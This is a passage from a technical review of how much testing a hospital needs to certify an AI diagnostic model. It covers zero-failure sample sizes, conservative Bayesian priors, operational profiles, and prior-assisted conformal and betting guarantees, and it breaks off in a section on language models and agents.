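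*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows when this loss of accuracy is avoidable. If the permitted gap between the miss frequency and the target shrinks no faster than 1/√T, a method can satisfy the limit on every sequence of patients and, when the patients are independent draws from one population, still match the accuracy of split conformal prediction up to a constant factor. The paper's method uses the ordinary split conformal list unless doing so would break the limit. If the permitted gap shrinks faster, as it does with a fixed step size, no method can do both.

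## How much testing can earlier evidence of reliability replace?

Earlier evidence can replace much, and sometimes all, of the testing that a strict reliability target requires. This is safe only if the hospital has good reason to think that the evidence applies to the new model. If the reason is weak, a cautious calculation can require more tests than using no earlier evidence at all.

The saving matters most for rare failures. Suppose the hospital accepts that the lists miss 10% of diagnoses overall, but wants fewer than 1 scan in 1,000 to result in a failure, meaning a list that omits a life-threatening diagnosis. If the model has no failures on the 99 scans, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3%, which is 30 times its target.

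### Starting from nothing

A model with failure rate p gets through n independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the hospital needs a test that a model failing exactly that often would pass at most 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2.

The hospital therefore needs 2,995 cases without a failure. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, it would need 29,956. Both numbers come from the Clopper–Pearson bound for zero failures and are roughly 3 divided by the target rate. A single failure raises the first number to about 4,740.

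*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a similar claim about injuries would take only a few million miles.

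Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for t hours without failing. If the analyst starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, the probability that the program survives another s hours is t/(t + s), so it has only an even chance of running for another t hours. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

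Targets of this size can be reasonable. Civil aircraft systems commonly have to stay below one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They conclude that anyone who wants this level of assurance must start with very strong prior beliefs and have scientific grounds for them.

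### Counting earlier cases

The simplest way to add prior knowledge is to count old cases as if they were new ones. A Bayesian can do this with a Beta prior on the failure rate. Under Beta(1, b), the probability that the failure rate is at most p is 1 − (1 − p)ᵇ. Under Beta(1, 1), every rate is equally likely, and each case without a failure adds 1 to b. To give a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, b must reach 2,995.

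Suppose an earlier version of the model had no failures in about 2,000 cases. If the hospital counts each old case as one new case, it starts from Beta(1, 2000) and needs only 995 new cases instead of 2,995. If it counts every four old cases as one new case, it starts from Beta(1, 500) and needs 2,495. Statisticians call the second option a power prior because it raises the probability of the old data to a power, here ¼.

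There is no formula for the discount. The vendor could compare the failure rates of many past versions to see how much they changed with each update, but it would learn little when failures are rare, because versions with zero, one or two failures in 2,000 cases could have very different rates or the same one. In practice the discount is a judgement about similarity, so the hospital should calculate the required number of cases for several discounts and see whether its decision depends on the choice.

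Stating doubt about the old record directly, as a probability, can add very little to the testing required. Suppose staff think there is a 25% chance that the old record applies in full, and a 75% chance that it is irrelevant and every failure rate is equally likely. Under Bayes' rule, they need about 1,020 cases without a failure, compared with 995 if they give the record full credit. The doubt adds so few cases because treating every failure rate as equally likely puts nearly all of the 75% on models that fail very often, which a short run without failures rules out. An update that fails in 1 case in 800 is a more realistic danger, and it would get through 1,020 cases without a failure 28% of the time.

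### When does an old record count?

Littlewood and Strigini treat a product's history as a sample from a population of similar products. The sample may be too small, and the new product may not belong to the population. They consider the second problem especially hard for software, because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

Other branches of engineering rely on small design changes. A manufacturer redesigns one part, shows by ordinary tests that it is better than the old one, and infers that the whole machine is no worse. This inference is weaker for software because a correction to a program may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to the harm a bad correction can do. It is weaker still for a retrained neural network, since retraining can change every weight and the vendor can't point to a part that stayed the same.

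The strictest policy is to count only tests of the current version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes this position on reliability claims for self-driving cars and requires some road testing of every software version. A hospital could reasonably relax the rule if the vendor changed only the display software and the new version gives identical scores on a large set of stored scans. Earlier evidence deserves much less credit if the model's architecture or training data has changed, even if a regulator accepted the two products as substantially equivalent.

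### The worst prior that fits a stated belief

A Beta prior assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, but most experts don't have such detailed beliefs. They may be able to defend only one statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000". Conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior consistent with that statement and reports the least favourable result.

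*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) traces the problem to the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. The reactor's software-based protection system was supposed to fail in at most 1 demand in 10,000, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup, and the regulators accepted that figure. Some of the reasoning seems to have been that high confidence in the stricter figure justified treating the weaker one as certain.

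Bishop and colleagues asked whether such reasoning is ever sound. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails in at most 1 demand in 100,000. The expert has not described the remaining 1%, so in the worst case there is a 1% chance that the system always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is then 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1, or just over 1 in 100. That is about ten times the 1 in 1,000 the expert might have thought safe to assume.

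Tests help a lot here, because even one success rules out a system that always fails. The hospital wants to claim a failure rate of at most p = 1 in 1,000 after n cases without a failure. Let θ be the prior probability that the rate is at most ε = 1 in 10,000.

1. The worst place for the probability θ is exactly at ε. Of all the rates the belief allows, this one makes a run without failures least likely, so the run gives the least support to the belief.
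2. The worst place for the remaining 1 − θ is just above p. The claim is then false, but the model still has as good a chance of passing the test as any model for which the claim is false.
3. Bayes' rule gives the lowest possible confidence in the claim:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

4. Setting this to the required confidence c and solving for n gives

n = ln( c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ) / ln( (1 − ε)/(1 − p) ).

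For 95% confidence, the hospital needs these numbers of cases without a failure:

| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

With 90% prior confidence, the hospital avoids testing nearly three quarters of the 2,995 cases. With 50%, it needs more cases than it would with no prior. The prior reduces testing only when confidence is above about 56%. At 50%, the conservative calculation gives a 50% probability to a model that is only just too unreliable, which is the hardest kind to detect, whereas the frequentist calculation gives no probability to any model.

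Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove a more general theorem that also allows for failures during testing and reduces to the formula above when there are none. They apply it to a company that aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers, but needs to show only that they are as safe. Their results match the formula's. If the company is 90% sure that it has met its own goal, it needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. If it is only 10% sure, it needs 476 million.

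The company can never use this belief to claim more than its goal, however far its cars drive. In the worst case, every car that meets the goal only just meets it, so the belief gives no reason to expect better. Likewise, the hospital could not use its belief about 1 in 10,000 to claim 1 in 20,000.

The belief also needs evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that turned out to be safe. For a car, they would rely largely on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings it to a stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) connects evidence that a program is correct with claims about its failure probability. If staff could be 90% sure that software has no faults, ε would be 0 and the hospital would need 747 cases.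 Nobody could justify that confidence in a network that reads scans, but it might be justified for a short program that sends uncertain scans to a radiologist.

### What one failure costs

Prior belief that a model is good reduces the testing needed while no failures occur, but after the first failure it can mean more tests are needed than without the prior. The observed failure would be very unlikely from a model that almost never fails, so the least favourable prior now assumes that a good model is nearly perfect. The hospital therefore has to set a lower limit on a good model's failure rate. If it can argue for a limit of one failure in a million scans, a single failure raises the requirement from 830 cases to about 7,660, compared with about 4,740 without the prior.

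If the hospital can't set a lower limit on the failure rate, the failure reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no amount of further testing restores it. Without that limit, the only good models might be ones that never fail, in which case the failure would prove that this model isn't good.

Zhao and colleagues found the same effect. For a target of 4.12 deaths per billion miles and one observed death, a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles. The conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence that the cars are far safer than the target. The researchers argue that the extra miles serve public safety because the ordinary priors contain unjustified optimistic assumptions.

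### Carrying evidence across an update

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a new version of a system, or to the same version in a new city. The assessor states how confident they are that the old version met its goal, and how confident they are that the new version is no worse. The second belief replaces the discount and has a clearer meaning than "four old cases count as one".

Suppose the hospital has 2,000 cases without a failure from the old version and was 90% sure beforehand that the old version's rate was at most 1 in 10,000. Their formula gives the number of new cases it needs for the 1-in-1,000 claim:

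| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New cases needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0 |
| 95% | 612 |
| 90% | 1,324 |
| 80% | 2,174 |

The result depends heavily on how confident staff are, which they would find hard to quantify precisely. Few people could explain why they were 99% sure rather than 95%, yet that difference changes the number of labelled scans needed by 612.

In Zhao and colleagues' car example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. A company that is certain the new version is no worse needs no further testing. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. Zhao and colleagues also consider ignoring the old version and testing the new one from scratch. But the 69 million miles relied on 90% confidence in the old version's design, and a company with the same confidence in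 the new design can use that belief directly.

Beyond a certain point, a longer record for the old version makes the requirement stricter. An extremely good record suggests that the old version is nearly perfect, but it does not rule out the possibility that the update made things worse. The worst-case prior puts more weight on that possibility as the record grows.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the idea to a car that moves from winter to summer driving. Adverse conditions make up 14% of situations in winter and 9% in summer, which is why they are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. They report that 1,000 winter situations without a failure can replace about 120 in summer. That figure is doubtful, because with 200 summer situations and no winter record, they report a worst-case confidence of 84.4%,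 while their stated beliefs give 82.7%. The example still shows where a figure like 90% might come from, although getting from less bad weather to 90% confidence remains a judgement.

### Operational profiles

All these numbers are based on the assumption that test cases occur in the same proportions as cases in use. Reliability engineers call those proportions the operational profile. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), which presents the first version of a reliability method for image classifiers, credits the concept to Musa's 1993 work.

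As with the day and night scans, a change in the mix can raise a model's failure rate above its target. If the model fails in 1 routine scan in 10,000 and 1 emergency scan in 400, its overall failure rate is about 1 in 2,900 when 10% of scans are emergencies, but about 1 in 940 when 40% are. Testing on 2,995 cases from the first mix therefore doesn't prove that the model meets its target at a hospital with the second, and reweighting the cases to match that hospital would reduce the effective sample size.

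A change of profile also weakens any argument that a system has proved itself in use. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls this a major challenge for all such arguments and notes that the published theorems on conservative Bayesian inference assume a constant profile. One response is to measure the mismatch between testing and use. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares the mix of weather, road types and similar features in a set of test scenarios with the mix expected in use. Since nobody knows the mix in use exactly, the result is a range rather than a single score.

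*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the profile to estimate a deep network's failure rate in four steps.

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate how often inputs from each cell occur in use.
3. Test many slightly altered inputs within a cell and record the share that the network gets wrong.
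4. Multiply each cell's error share by its frequency and add up the results.

This gives the probability that the network misclassifies a random input from the profile. Errors on a kind of image that hardly ever occurs add little to this probability, even if the network is very sensitive to small changes in such images. Dong and colleagues present the result as a source for the prior that the earlier work on cars assumed. It could give the hospital evidence for its 90%, but altered copies of known scans are not scans of new patients. A disease missing from the known scans would have no cell, or a cell with the wrong frequency.

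Researchers have begun to use operational profiles for language models. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark score can't be used as a measure of reliability when users' tasks differ from the benchmark's. They weight each kind of task by how often users ask for it, and use results in one area, such as Python programming, to inform estimates for a related one, such as C++. Like the conservative method, their method uses a set of priors instead of a single one, but it reports the whole range of resulting estimates, not only the worst.

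Studies in this field use few test cases compared with the number needed to show that failures are rare. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) evaluates ways of choosing 200 cases, a typical number in earlier work, to estimate the accuracy of language models on programming tasks. This may be enough to distinguish 85% accuracy from 95%. But if 200 randomly chosen cases contain no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 1.5%, or 15 times the hospital's target.

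### Conservative compared with what?

A prior is worst-case only for a particular claim, a statistical model and the evidence the assessor supplies. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior for one measure, such as confidence that the failure rate is below a limit, can be too favourable for another, such as the expected failure rate. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find that yet another prior is the worst for the probability that the next m cases all succeed. They describe the method as conservative only in a relative sense.

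Missing details in the operating record can make an assessment far too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can fail by stepping in needlessly or by not stepping in when it should. Whether the assessor distinguishes these two kinds of failure has no effect on the result until a failure occurs, but can change it greatly after just one. In an extreme example with about 900 billion earlier successes, an assessor who counts the two kinds separately needs roughly 10 trillion more successes to regain the same confidence, about a thousand times as many as one who counts them together.

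Popov had similarly objected that conservative inference ignoring a car's operating modes was sometimes less cautious than an ordinary Bayesian analysis that included them. Salako and Muhammad reply that the guarantee covers only priors applied to the same evidence and the same model of failures. If an assessor knows the kind of failure, the analysis should include it. If the log doesn't record it, they recommend calculating the result for every possible combination and taking the lowest.

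They also drop the assumption that cases are independent. A long run without failures may then mean only that the system has been through a quiet period. As the run gets longer, the worst-case confidence rises at first but eventually falls back towards zero, and it falls sooner if the assessor has more doubt about independence. For the hospital, 830 consecutive scans from one calm month are weaker evidence than 830 scans spread at random over a year.

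### Does the prior decide the answer?

The main objection to all these methods is that, for rare failures, the prior may determine the conclusion before testing begins. The hospital that is 95% sure of its model needs no tests, while the one that is 50% sure needs 3,270. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that an assessor who has tested a program for only a thousand hours can't show that it will probably run for a million without essentially believing so from the start.

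Defenders of conservative inference say weak data are the reason to use it. Zhao and colleagues argue that a full prior is dangerous when there are few or no failures, because the answer depends on details of the prior's shape that nobody believes or has checked. The conservative method reduces the prior to one or two explicit numbers, which a regulator can challenge, and assumes the worst about the rest. Salako and Muhammad (2025) show that the worst-case answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the beliefs an assessor can defend become more detailed and precise. Refusing to state a prior would not have removed judgement from the Sizewell decision, because the experts' confidence mattered even though nobody wrote it down as a number.

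This is a good defence of the method against other Bayesian methods, but it doesn't justify the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula that suggests how much evidence would. If a development process has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor began with no opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, a vendor would need eight earlier models, all with failure rates of at most 1 in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 29,956 cases without a failure per model, or about 240,000 in total. A vendor with models in many hospitals may have records on that scale, provided that someone checked the diagnoses, but a new company would not.

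If the prior is wrong, the shorter tests also offer much less protection. The last column of this table gives the probability that a model that fails in exactly 1 case in 1,000 passes the test anyway:

| Prior | Cases needed | Chance that the bad model passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,995 | 5% |
| Beta(1, 500) | 2,495 | 8% |
| Beta(1, 2000) | 995 | 37% |
| Conservative, 90% sure | 830 | 44% |
| Conservative, 50% sure | 3,270 | 4% |

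"Conservative" refers to the parts of the prior that the staff left open, not to the 90%. If they are wrong about the 90%, a model that just misses the target has a 44% chance of passing their test.

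## Can prior knowledge tighten a guarantee that stays valid when the prior is wrong?

Prior knowledge can make prediction sets smaller, or let a hospital reach a conclusion from fewer labelled cases, under a guarantee that holds even if the prior is wrong. A prediction set is a list of diagnoses, or an interval when the answer is a number. Hybrid methods use the prior to determine which answers look plausible or which test the hospital runs, and a separate frequentist step to provide the guarantee.

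In conformal prediction, the prior affects only the conformity score. Whatever the prior, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so a wrong prior can make the sets larger but can't make them miss more often. Deliu and Liseo stress that this holds for any working model, any prior and any sample size. The hospital can therefore use a colleague's opinion without knowing whether it is right. But it gains less than from the priors for rare failures, which reduce the testing needed but give false assurance if wrong.

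### A Bayesian model as the score

In *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, Fong and Holmes (2021) start from a Bayesian model that predicts the answer y from the input x. The model's posterior predictive density is the density it gives an answer after averaging over the parameter values that the data leave plausible. A low density means a poor fit, so the density can serve as a conformity score with its order reversed. Fong and Holmes call the resulting method conformal Bayes.

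They use full conformal prediction, which refits the model for every provisional answer. Refitting a Bayesian model that often would be very slow, so they reweight the old posterior samples instead. This works because, by Bayes' rule, adding one case multiplies the posterior at each parameter value by the probability that value gives to the case.

1. Fit the model once and draw several thousand sets of parameter values, θ₁, …, θ_T, from the posterior.
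2. For a provisional answer y, give each draw a weight proportional to f(y | x, θₜ), the density it assigns to y for the new patient. Scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Use the weighted draws to compute the predictive density of every case, including the new one.
4. Keep y in the set if more than a share α of the n + 1 densities are at or below the new patient's density.

Fong and Holmes tested this on 442 patients, predicting how far their diabetes had progressed from ten measurements. They aimed for 80% coverage over 50 random splits. With a reasonable prior, the Bayesian intervals covered 80.6% of the true values and the conformal ones 80.8%, at almost the same width. They then used a prior that wrongly assumed very little noise. The Bayesian intervals shrank from 1.84 to 1.14 standard deviations and covered only 56.3%. The conformal intervals still covered 80.9%, and their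 width stayed at 1.87. Drawing the posterior samples took over 20 seconds, and the conformal step took less than one.

The bad prior did no harm here, probably because it hardly changed the ranking of the scores. The model predicts a bell curve of roughly the same width for every patient, so the ranking depends mainly on how far each answer lies from its prediction. Making all the curves too narrow leaves the ranking almost unchanged. A prior that moved the predictions themselves would have changed the ranking.

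Conformal Bayes can also share information between groups. In a simulation with five groups of ten cases, a Bayesian model used all the groups to improve its predictions for each one, and conformal Bayes then ranked each new case only within its own group. The target was 80% coverage, but the model wrongly assumed that every group was equally noisy. Its own intervals covered 52% of answers in the noisiest group and 100% in the quietest, while the conformal intervals covered 81% and 84%. When the assumption was correct, both methods came close to the target, but the conformal intervals were 13% wider. A hospital could use adults' scans to improve the score for children and still calibrate on children alone.

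Conformal Bayes requires the model's formula and its posterior samples, which the hospital doesn't have for the vendor's network. The hospital could instead fit its own small Bayesian model that takes the network's output as an input.

### The smallest sets on average

If the true probability of each diagnosis were known, it would give the best possible score. With only a prior, the posterior predictive density can be used instead. Hoff (2021) shows in *Bayes-optimal prediction with frequentist coverage control* that, among all prediction sets with the same coverage under every data distribution, the conformal set based on this density has the smallest expected size, averaged over the prior.

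The proof supposes that someone knows all n + 1 answers but not which one is new.

1. Each answer is equally likely to be the new one. Hoff shows that a method with exactly 90% coverage for every distribution must accept exactly 90% of these possibilities, for almost every collection of answers. It can choose only which 10% to reject.
2. Accepting an answer makes the set larger. The expected cost is proportional to the prior probability density of the other n answers, since that is how often the method would face those data.
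3. The density of all n + 1 answers together doesn't depend on their order. It equals the density of the other n multiplied by the predictive density of the answer in question. The costliest answers to accept are therefore those with the lowest predictive density, and the method should reject those.

The coverage holds even if the prior is unrealistic. Hoff gives the example of a prior that allows only normal distributions. The resulting sets still have exact coverage under every continuous distribution, but they may be large if the true distribution is far from normal.

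The theorem is about the average size of the sets under the prior. It doesn't limit their size when the prior is wrong, and a confident prior can then lead to large sets.

### When the prior misleads

*Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron, 2026) introduces Robust Bayes-Assisted Shrinkage (RoBAS), which is meant to keep the benefit of a good prior and limit the harm from a bad one. RoBAS works with a black-box model because it puts a prior only on the model's errors, which it expects to average about zero.

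Suppose a model measures tumours in millimetres, and the error r is the true size minus the prediction. Two simple scores are available:

- The distance from zero, |r|, trusts the model to be right on average.
- The distance from the average error, |r − r̄|, corrects for a model that is consistently too high or too low.

If the true sizes are all 5 to 15 mm above the predictions, the first score gives an interval about 30 mm wide, because it must extend 15 mm in both directions. The second gives an interval only about 10 mm wide. But if the model is right on average, the first score is better in small samples, because an average of ten errors is uncertain.

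The simpler version of RoBAS moves between the two. Its score is |r − a r̄|, where

a = 1 − s² / (n r̄²), or 0 if this is negative.

Here s² is the variance of the errors, so s²/n is roughly how large r̄² would be by chance alone. With ten tumours and a standard deviation of 3 mm, s²/n is 0.9. If the average error is 0.5 mm, a is 0 and the method makes no correction. If the average error is 2 mm, a is 0.78 and the method corrects for about 1.6 mm. At 10 mm, a is 0.99 and it corrects for almost all of the average error. The method recalculates r̄ and a for each case from the other cases, including the new one with its provisional answer, so the rank argument still holds.

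The fuller version uses a heavy-tailed prior, which concentrates on errors that average near zero but leaves some probability for a very large bias. A normal prior with a fixed width gives a large bias almost no probability, so it keeps pulling the correction towards zero. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues prove that, as the average error grows, the heavy-tailed score comes to rank answers in the same way as their distance from the average. They also show that a Bayesian with a neutral prior on the bias would use this distance as the score, so RoBAS falls back to a neutral prior when its own is misleading.

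They tested the scores on a model that estimates age from photographs of faces. It was trained on people aged 18 to 50, and they calibrated and tested it either on the same age range or on people over 50. The target error rate was 10%. The table gives the average interval widths over 300 trials:

| Score | 18–50, 10 cases | Over 50, 10 cases | 18–50, 50 cases | Over 50, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
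| Distance from zero | 3.39 | 7.86 | 3.14 | 7.72 |
| Distance from average | 3.63 | 2.92 | 3.15 | 2.46 |
| Fixed prior | 3.45 | 5.02 | 3.14 | 4.68 |
| RoBAS, simple version | 3.50 | 2.90 | 3.14 | 2.46 |
| RoBAS, heavy-tailed | 3.44 | 2.86 | 3.14 | 2.45 |

The fixed prior has as much weight as the data, so it corrects only about half of the bias for the older people, while RoBAS corrects nearly all of it.

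The gain from a correct prior is small, though. With ten cases from the familiar age range, the heavy-tailed version's intervals are 5% narrower than those based on the distance from the average, and with 50 cases the difference disappears. Trusting the model when it is biased makes the intervals 2.7 times as wide as with RoBAS. A hospital with 99 cases could use the distance from the average and lose almost nothing. RoBAS is more useful for a small clinic, or for a rare subgroup with ten or twenty cases.

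These results depend on calibration cases that come from the same population as the deployment cases. Only the training data came from a different population, as when a hospital calibrates a vendor's model on its own patients.

### Choosing the smallest valid set

In *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection*, Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues (2026) treat calibration as a decision problem. They compute the score from the posterior predictive density and use the upper loss variable L⁺ to determine which thresholds meet the coverage target with a stated confidence. Among those thresholds, they look for the one with the smallest average set size.

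Ordinary sets can only grow as the threshold rises, so the solution to the decision problem is the smallest acceptable threshold, which Snell and Griffiths's rule already selects. The benefit comes from the shape of the sets. Suppose a scan suggests either a 5 mm cyst or a 40 mm tumour. A single interval that covers both must include every size in between, whereas a set based on the predictive density can consist of two short pieces. In an artificial test with two peaks, using such sets reduced the average set size from 4.82 to 2.07. The hospital's lists of diagnoses would not benefit, because a list can already leave out any diagnosis.

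Wu and colleagues also reran the diabetes test, asking for 80% coverage with 80% confidence. Under the bad prior, ordinary Bayesian intervals covered 49.2% of the true values, while their calibrated intervals covered 80.0%. This is good evidence that calibration restores the coverage lost to a bad prior, but it only weakly supports the 80% confidence level. With about 77 calibration patients, the L⁺ rule should allow 11 or 12 misses, which gives an average coverage of 83% to 85%. An average of 80.0% suggests that coverage fell below 80% in roughly half of the splits, when this should have happened in only a fifth.

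Other methods with similar names may lack the calibration step. Gibson (2025), in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap*, tunes the spread of a predictive distribution on validation cases, without ranking scores or computing a bound. On ten test functions with a 90% target, coverage ranged from 70% to 97.5%. Some of that variation is chance, since there were few test points, but the method has no finite-sample guarantee.

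### Betting with a prior

The betting bound, which rules out a risk at 95% confidence once an imaginary gambler's fortune has grown 20-fold, can also use a prior. Kilian, Cortinovis and Caron (2026), in *Asymptotically Log-Optimal Bayes-Assisted Confidence Sequences for Bounded Means*, use a Bayesian model to set the stakes. Before each case, the model forecasts the loss, and the gambler picks the stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of the resulting fortune.

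If the hospital tests whether its lists miss at least 10% of diagnoses, the gambler can stake a share s of the fortune on the next list being correct. A correct list multiplies the fortune by 1 + s/9 and a miss multiplies it by 1 − s. At a miss rate of exactly 10%, the game is fair for every s. The best stake for a gambler who expects a miss rate of p is s = 1 − 10p.

Suppose the earlier version missed 4 of 100 diagnoses, so the gambler stakes 60%. The result depends on the new version's true miss rate:

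- At 4%, the fortune typically reaches 20 times its starting value after about 120 scans.
- At 8%, the fortune typically shrinks, because the stake is too high. The hospital may fail to certify a model that meets its target.
- At 10% or more, the fortune has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, whatever the stakes.

A bad prior therefore wastes time and data, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the prior. The guarantee is also anytime-valid, so staff can stop as soon as they have enough evidence.

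To limit the harm from a bad prior, one version of the method mixes the prior's forecast with the losses seen so far. After n cases, the prior has a weight of κ/(κ + n), where the analyst chooses κ. With κ = 20, the prior has half the weight after 20 cases and a sixth after 100. Kilian and colleagues prove that, with this mixture, the logarithm of the fortune grows in the long run as fast as it would for a gambler who knew the true distribution of losses and always bet the best fixed stake.

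One test of the method was to choose which of four language models was best at sorting lists of 20 items, using priors from cheaper tests on shorter lists. At 90% confidence, the best version needed 85 calls to the models on average, compared with 98 for the same betting method without a prior, and it finished sooner in 35 of 50 runs. But the version that mixes forecasts also needed 98. In a comparison of two question-answering systems, the mixing version did best, needing 53 labelled examples on average instead of 65.

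The second test combined a few human labels with many machine predictions, and the prior was that the predictions were right on average. *Anytime-valid, Bayes-assisted, Prediction-Powered Inference* had already used priors of this kind, but its guarantee is approximate and relies on a large sample, whereas the newer method is valid at every sample size.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

The formula for a PAC-Bayes bound includes the prior. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and refers to bounds that hold with a stated probability over samples. David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s.

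Before training, the developer chooses a prior P over possible models, for example over a network's weights. After training on n independent cases, the developer chooses a second distribution Q, usually concentrated around the trained weights. For losses between 0 and 1, a common form of the bound states that, with probability β over the training cases, the following holds for every Q at once:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n / (1 − β))) / (2n) ).

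R(Q) is the average risk of a model drawn at random from Q, and R̂(Q) is its average loss on the training cases. The divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q/P) over models drawn from Q. It is zero when Q and P are the same and grows as Q shifts probability toward models that are unlikely under the prior P.

For example, suppose a model has a million weights, P and Q give each weight a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ, and the developer has 10,000 training cases. The divergence is the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2σ². If training moves each weight a tenth of σ from the centre of P, the divergence is 5,000, and at 95% confidence the bound adds 50 percentage points to the training loss. If the developer centres P on an earlier version of the model and each weight moves a hundredth of σ, the divergence is 50 and the bound adds 5.4 points. The earlier version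 must come from other data, because P can't depend on the 10,000 training cases.

In this setting, knowledge of an earlier version tightens the bound on risk. If the earlier version is a poor guide, the weights have to move further and the bound becomes looser, but it remains valid. The bound also requires no separate calibration set.

The hospital can't use this bound, because it has neither the model's weights nor a prior fixed before training. The vendor could compute the bound, but the vendor's training cases come from other patients, so the bound would limit the risk only for that population.

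The hospital could still apply the formula to the finished model and its own 99 scans. Because the model is fixed in advance, P and Q both put all their probability on it, so the divergence is zero and the prior has no further effect. The bound then adds 17.4 percentage points to the observed loss, compared with 12.3 for the simple Hoeffding bound. A prior would matter only if the hospital used the scans to choose between several finished models. If the chosen model had prior probability q, the divergence would be ln(1/q), so the bound would be tighter for a model the hospital had favoured from the start.

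### The minimum number of cases

A prior can't by itself lower the number of calibration cases a valid guarantee needs. In conformal prediction, a permitted error rate of 10% still requires at least nine cases. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also ran their tests with only five calibration cases, for which they had to raise the permitted error rate from 10% to 1/6 (16.7%). Hoff's sets have exactly constant coverage only when the permitted error rate α is a whole-number multiple of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of observed cases.

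A 10% limit at 95% confidence requires at least 29 cases without a miss, even with betting. A gambler who is certain that the model never fails can stake everything on each case. Each correct list then multiplies the gambler's money by 10/9, so after 29 cases it exceeds 20 times the starting amount. A gambler with no prior, who divides the starting money evenly among all possible stakes, needs 43 cases. A good prior can therefore save up to 14 cases, but the confident gambler would lose everything at the first miss.

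A better prior could not shorten the test to 28 cases, because a model that misses 10% of diagnoses would pass a test of that length slightly too often, whatever the hospital believed beforehand.

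## Do these guarantees carry over to language models and agents?

The guarantees carry over to a language model that answers separate questions, as long as the test questions are a fair sample of what users will ask and someone can score the answers. They carry over much less well to agents, models that take a series of actions, such as editing files or running programs. An agent's actions change the inputs it receives next, and few developers have a random sample of whole tasks to test it on.

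Researchers have applied conformal calibration here in at least four ways. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, filter false claims out of medical answers and also limit how far a new model departs from a trusted one. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, divide questions between a helpful model and a cautious one. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, certify industrial controllers that have learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The methods differ most in what they count as one calibration case:

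| Method | One calibration case | Loss | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim filtering | A question and its answer | Share of the remaining claims that are false | Exchangeable questions, correct fact-checks |
| Conformal Arbitrage | A prompt with a fixed set of answers | How far the chosen answer falls short of the best one, as scored by the cautious model | Exchangeable prompts |
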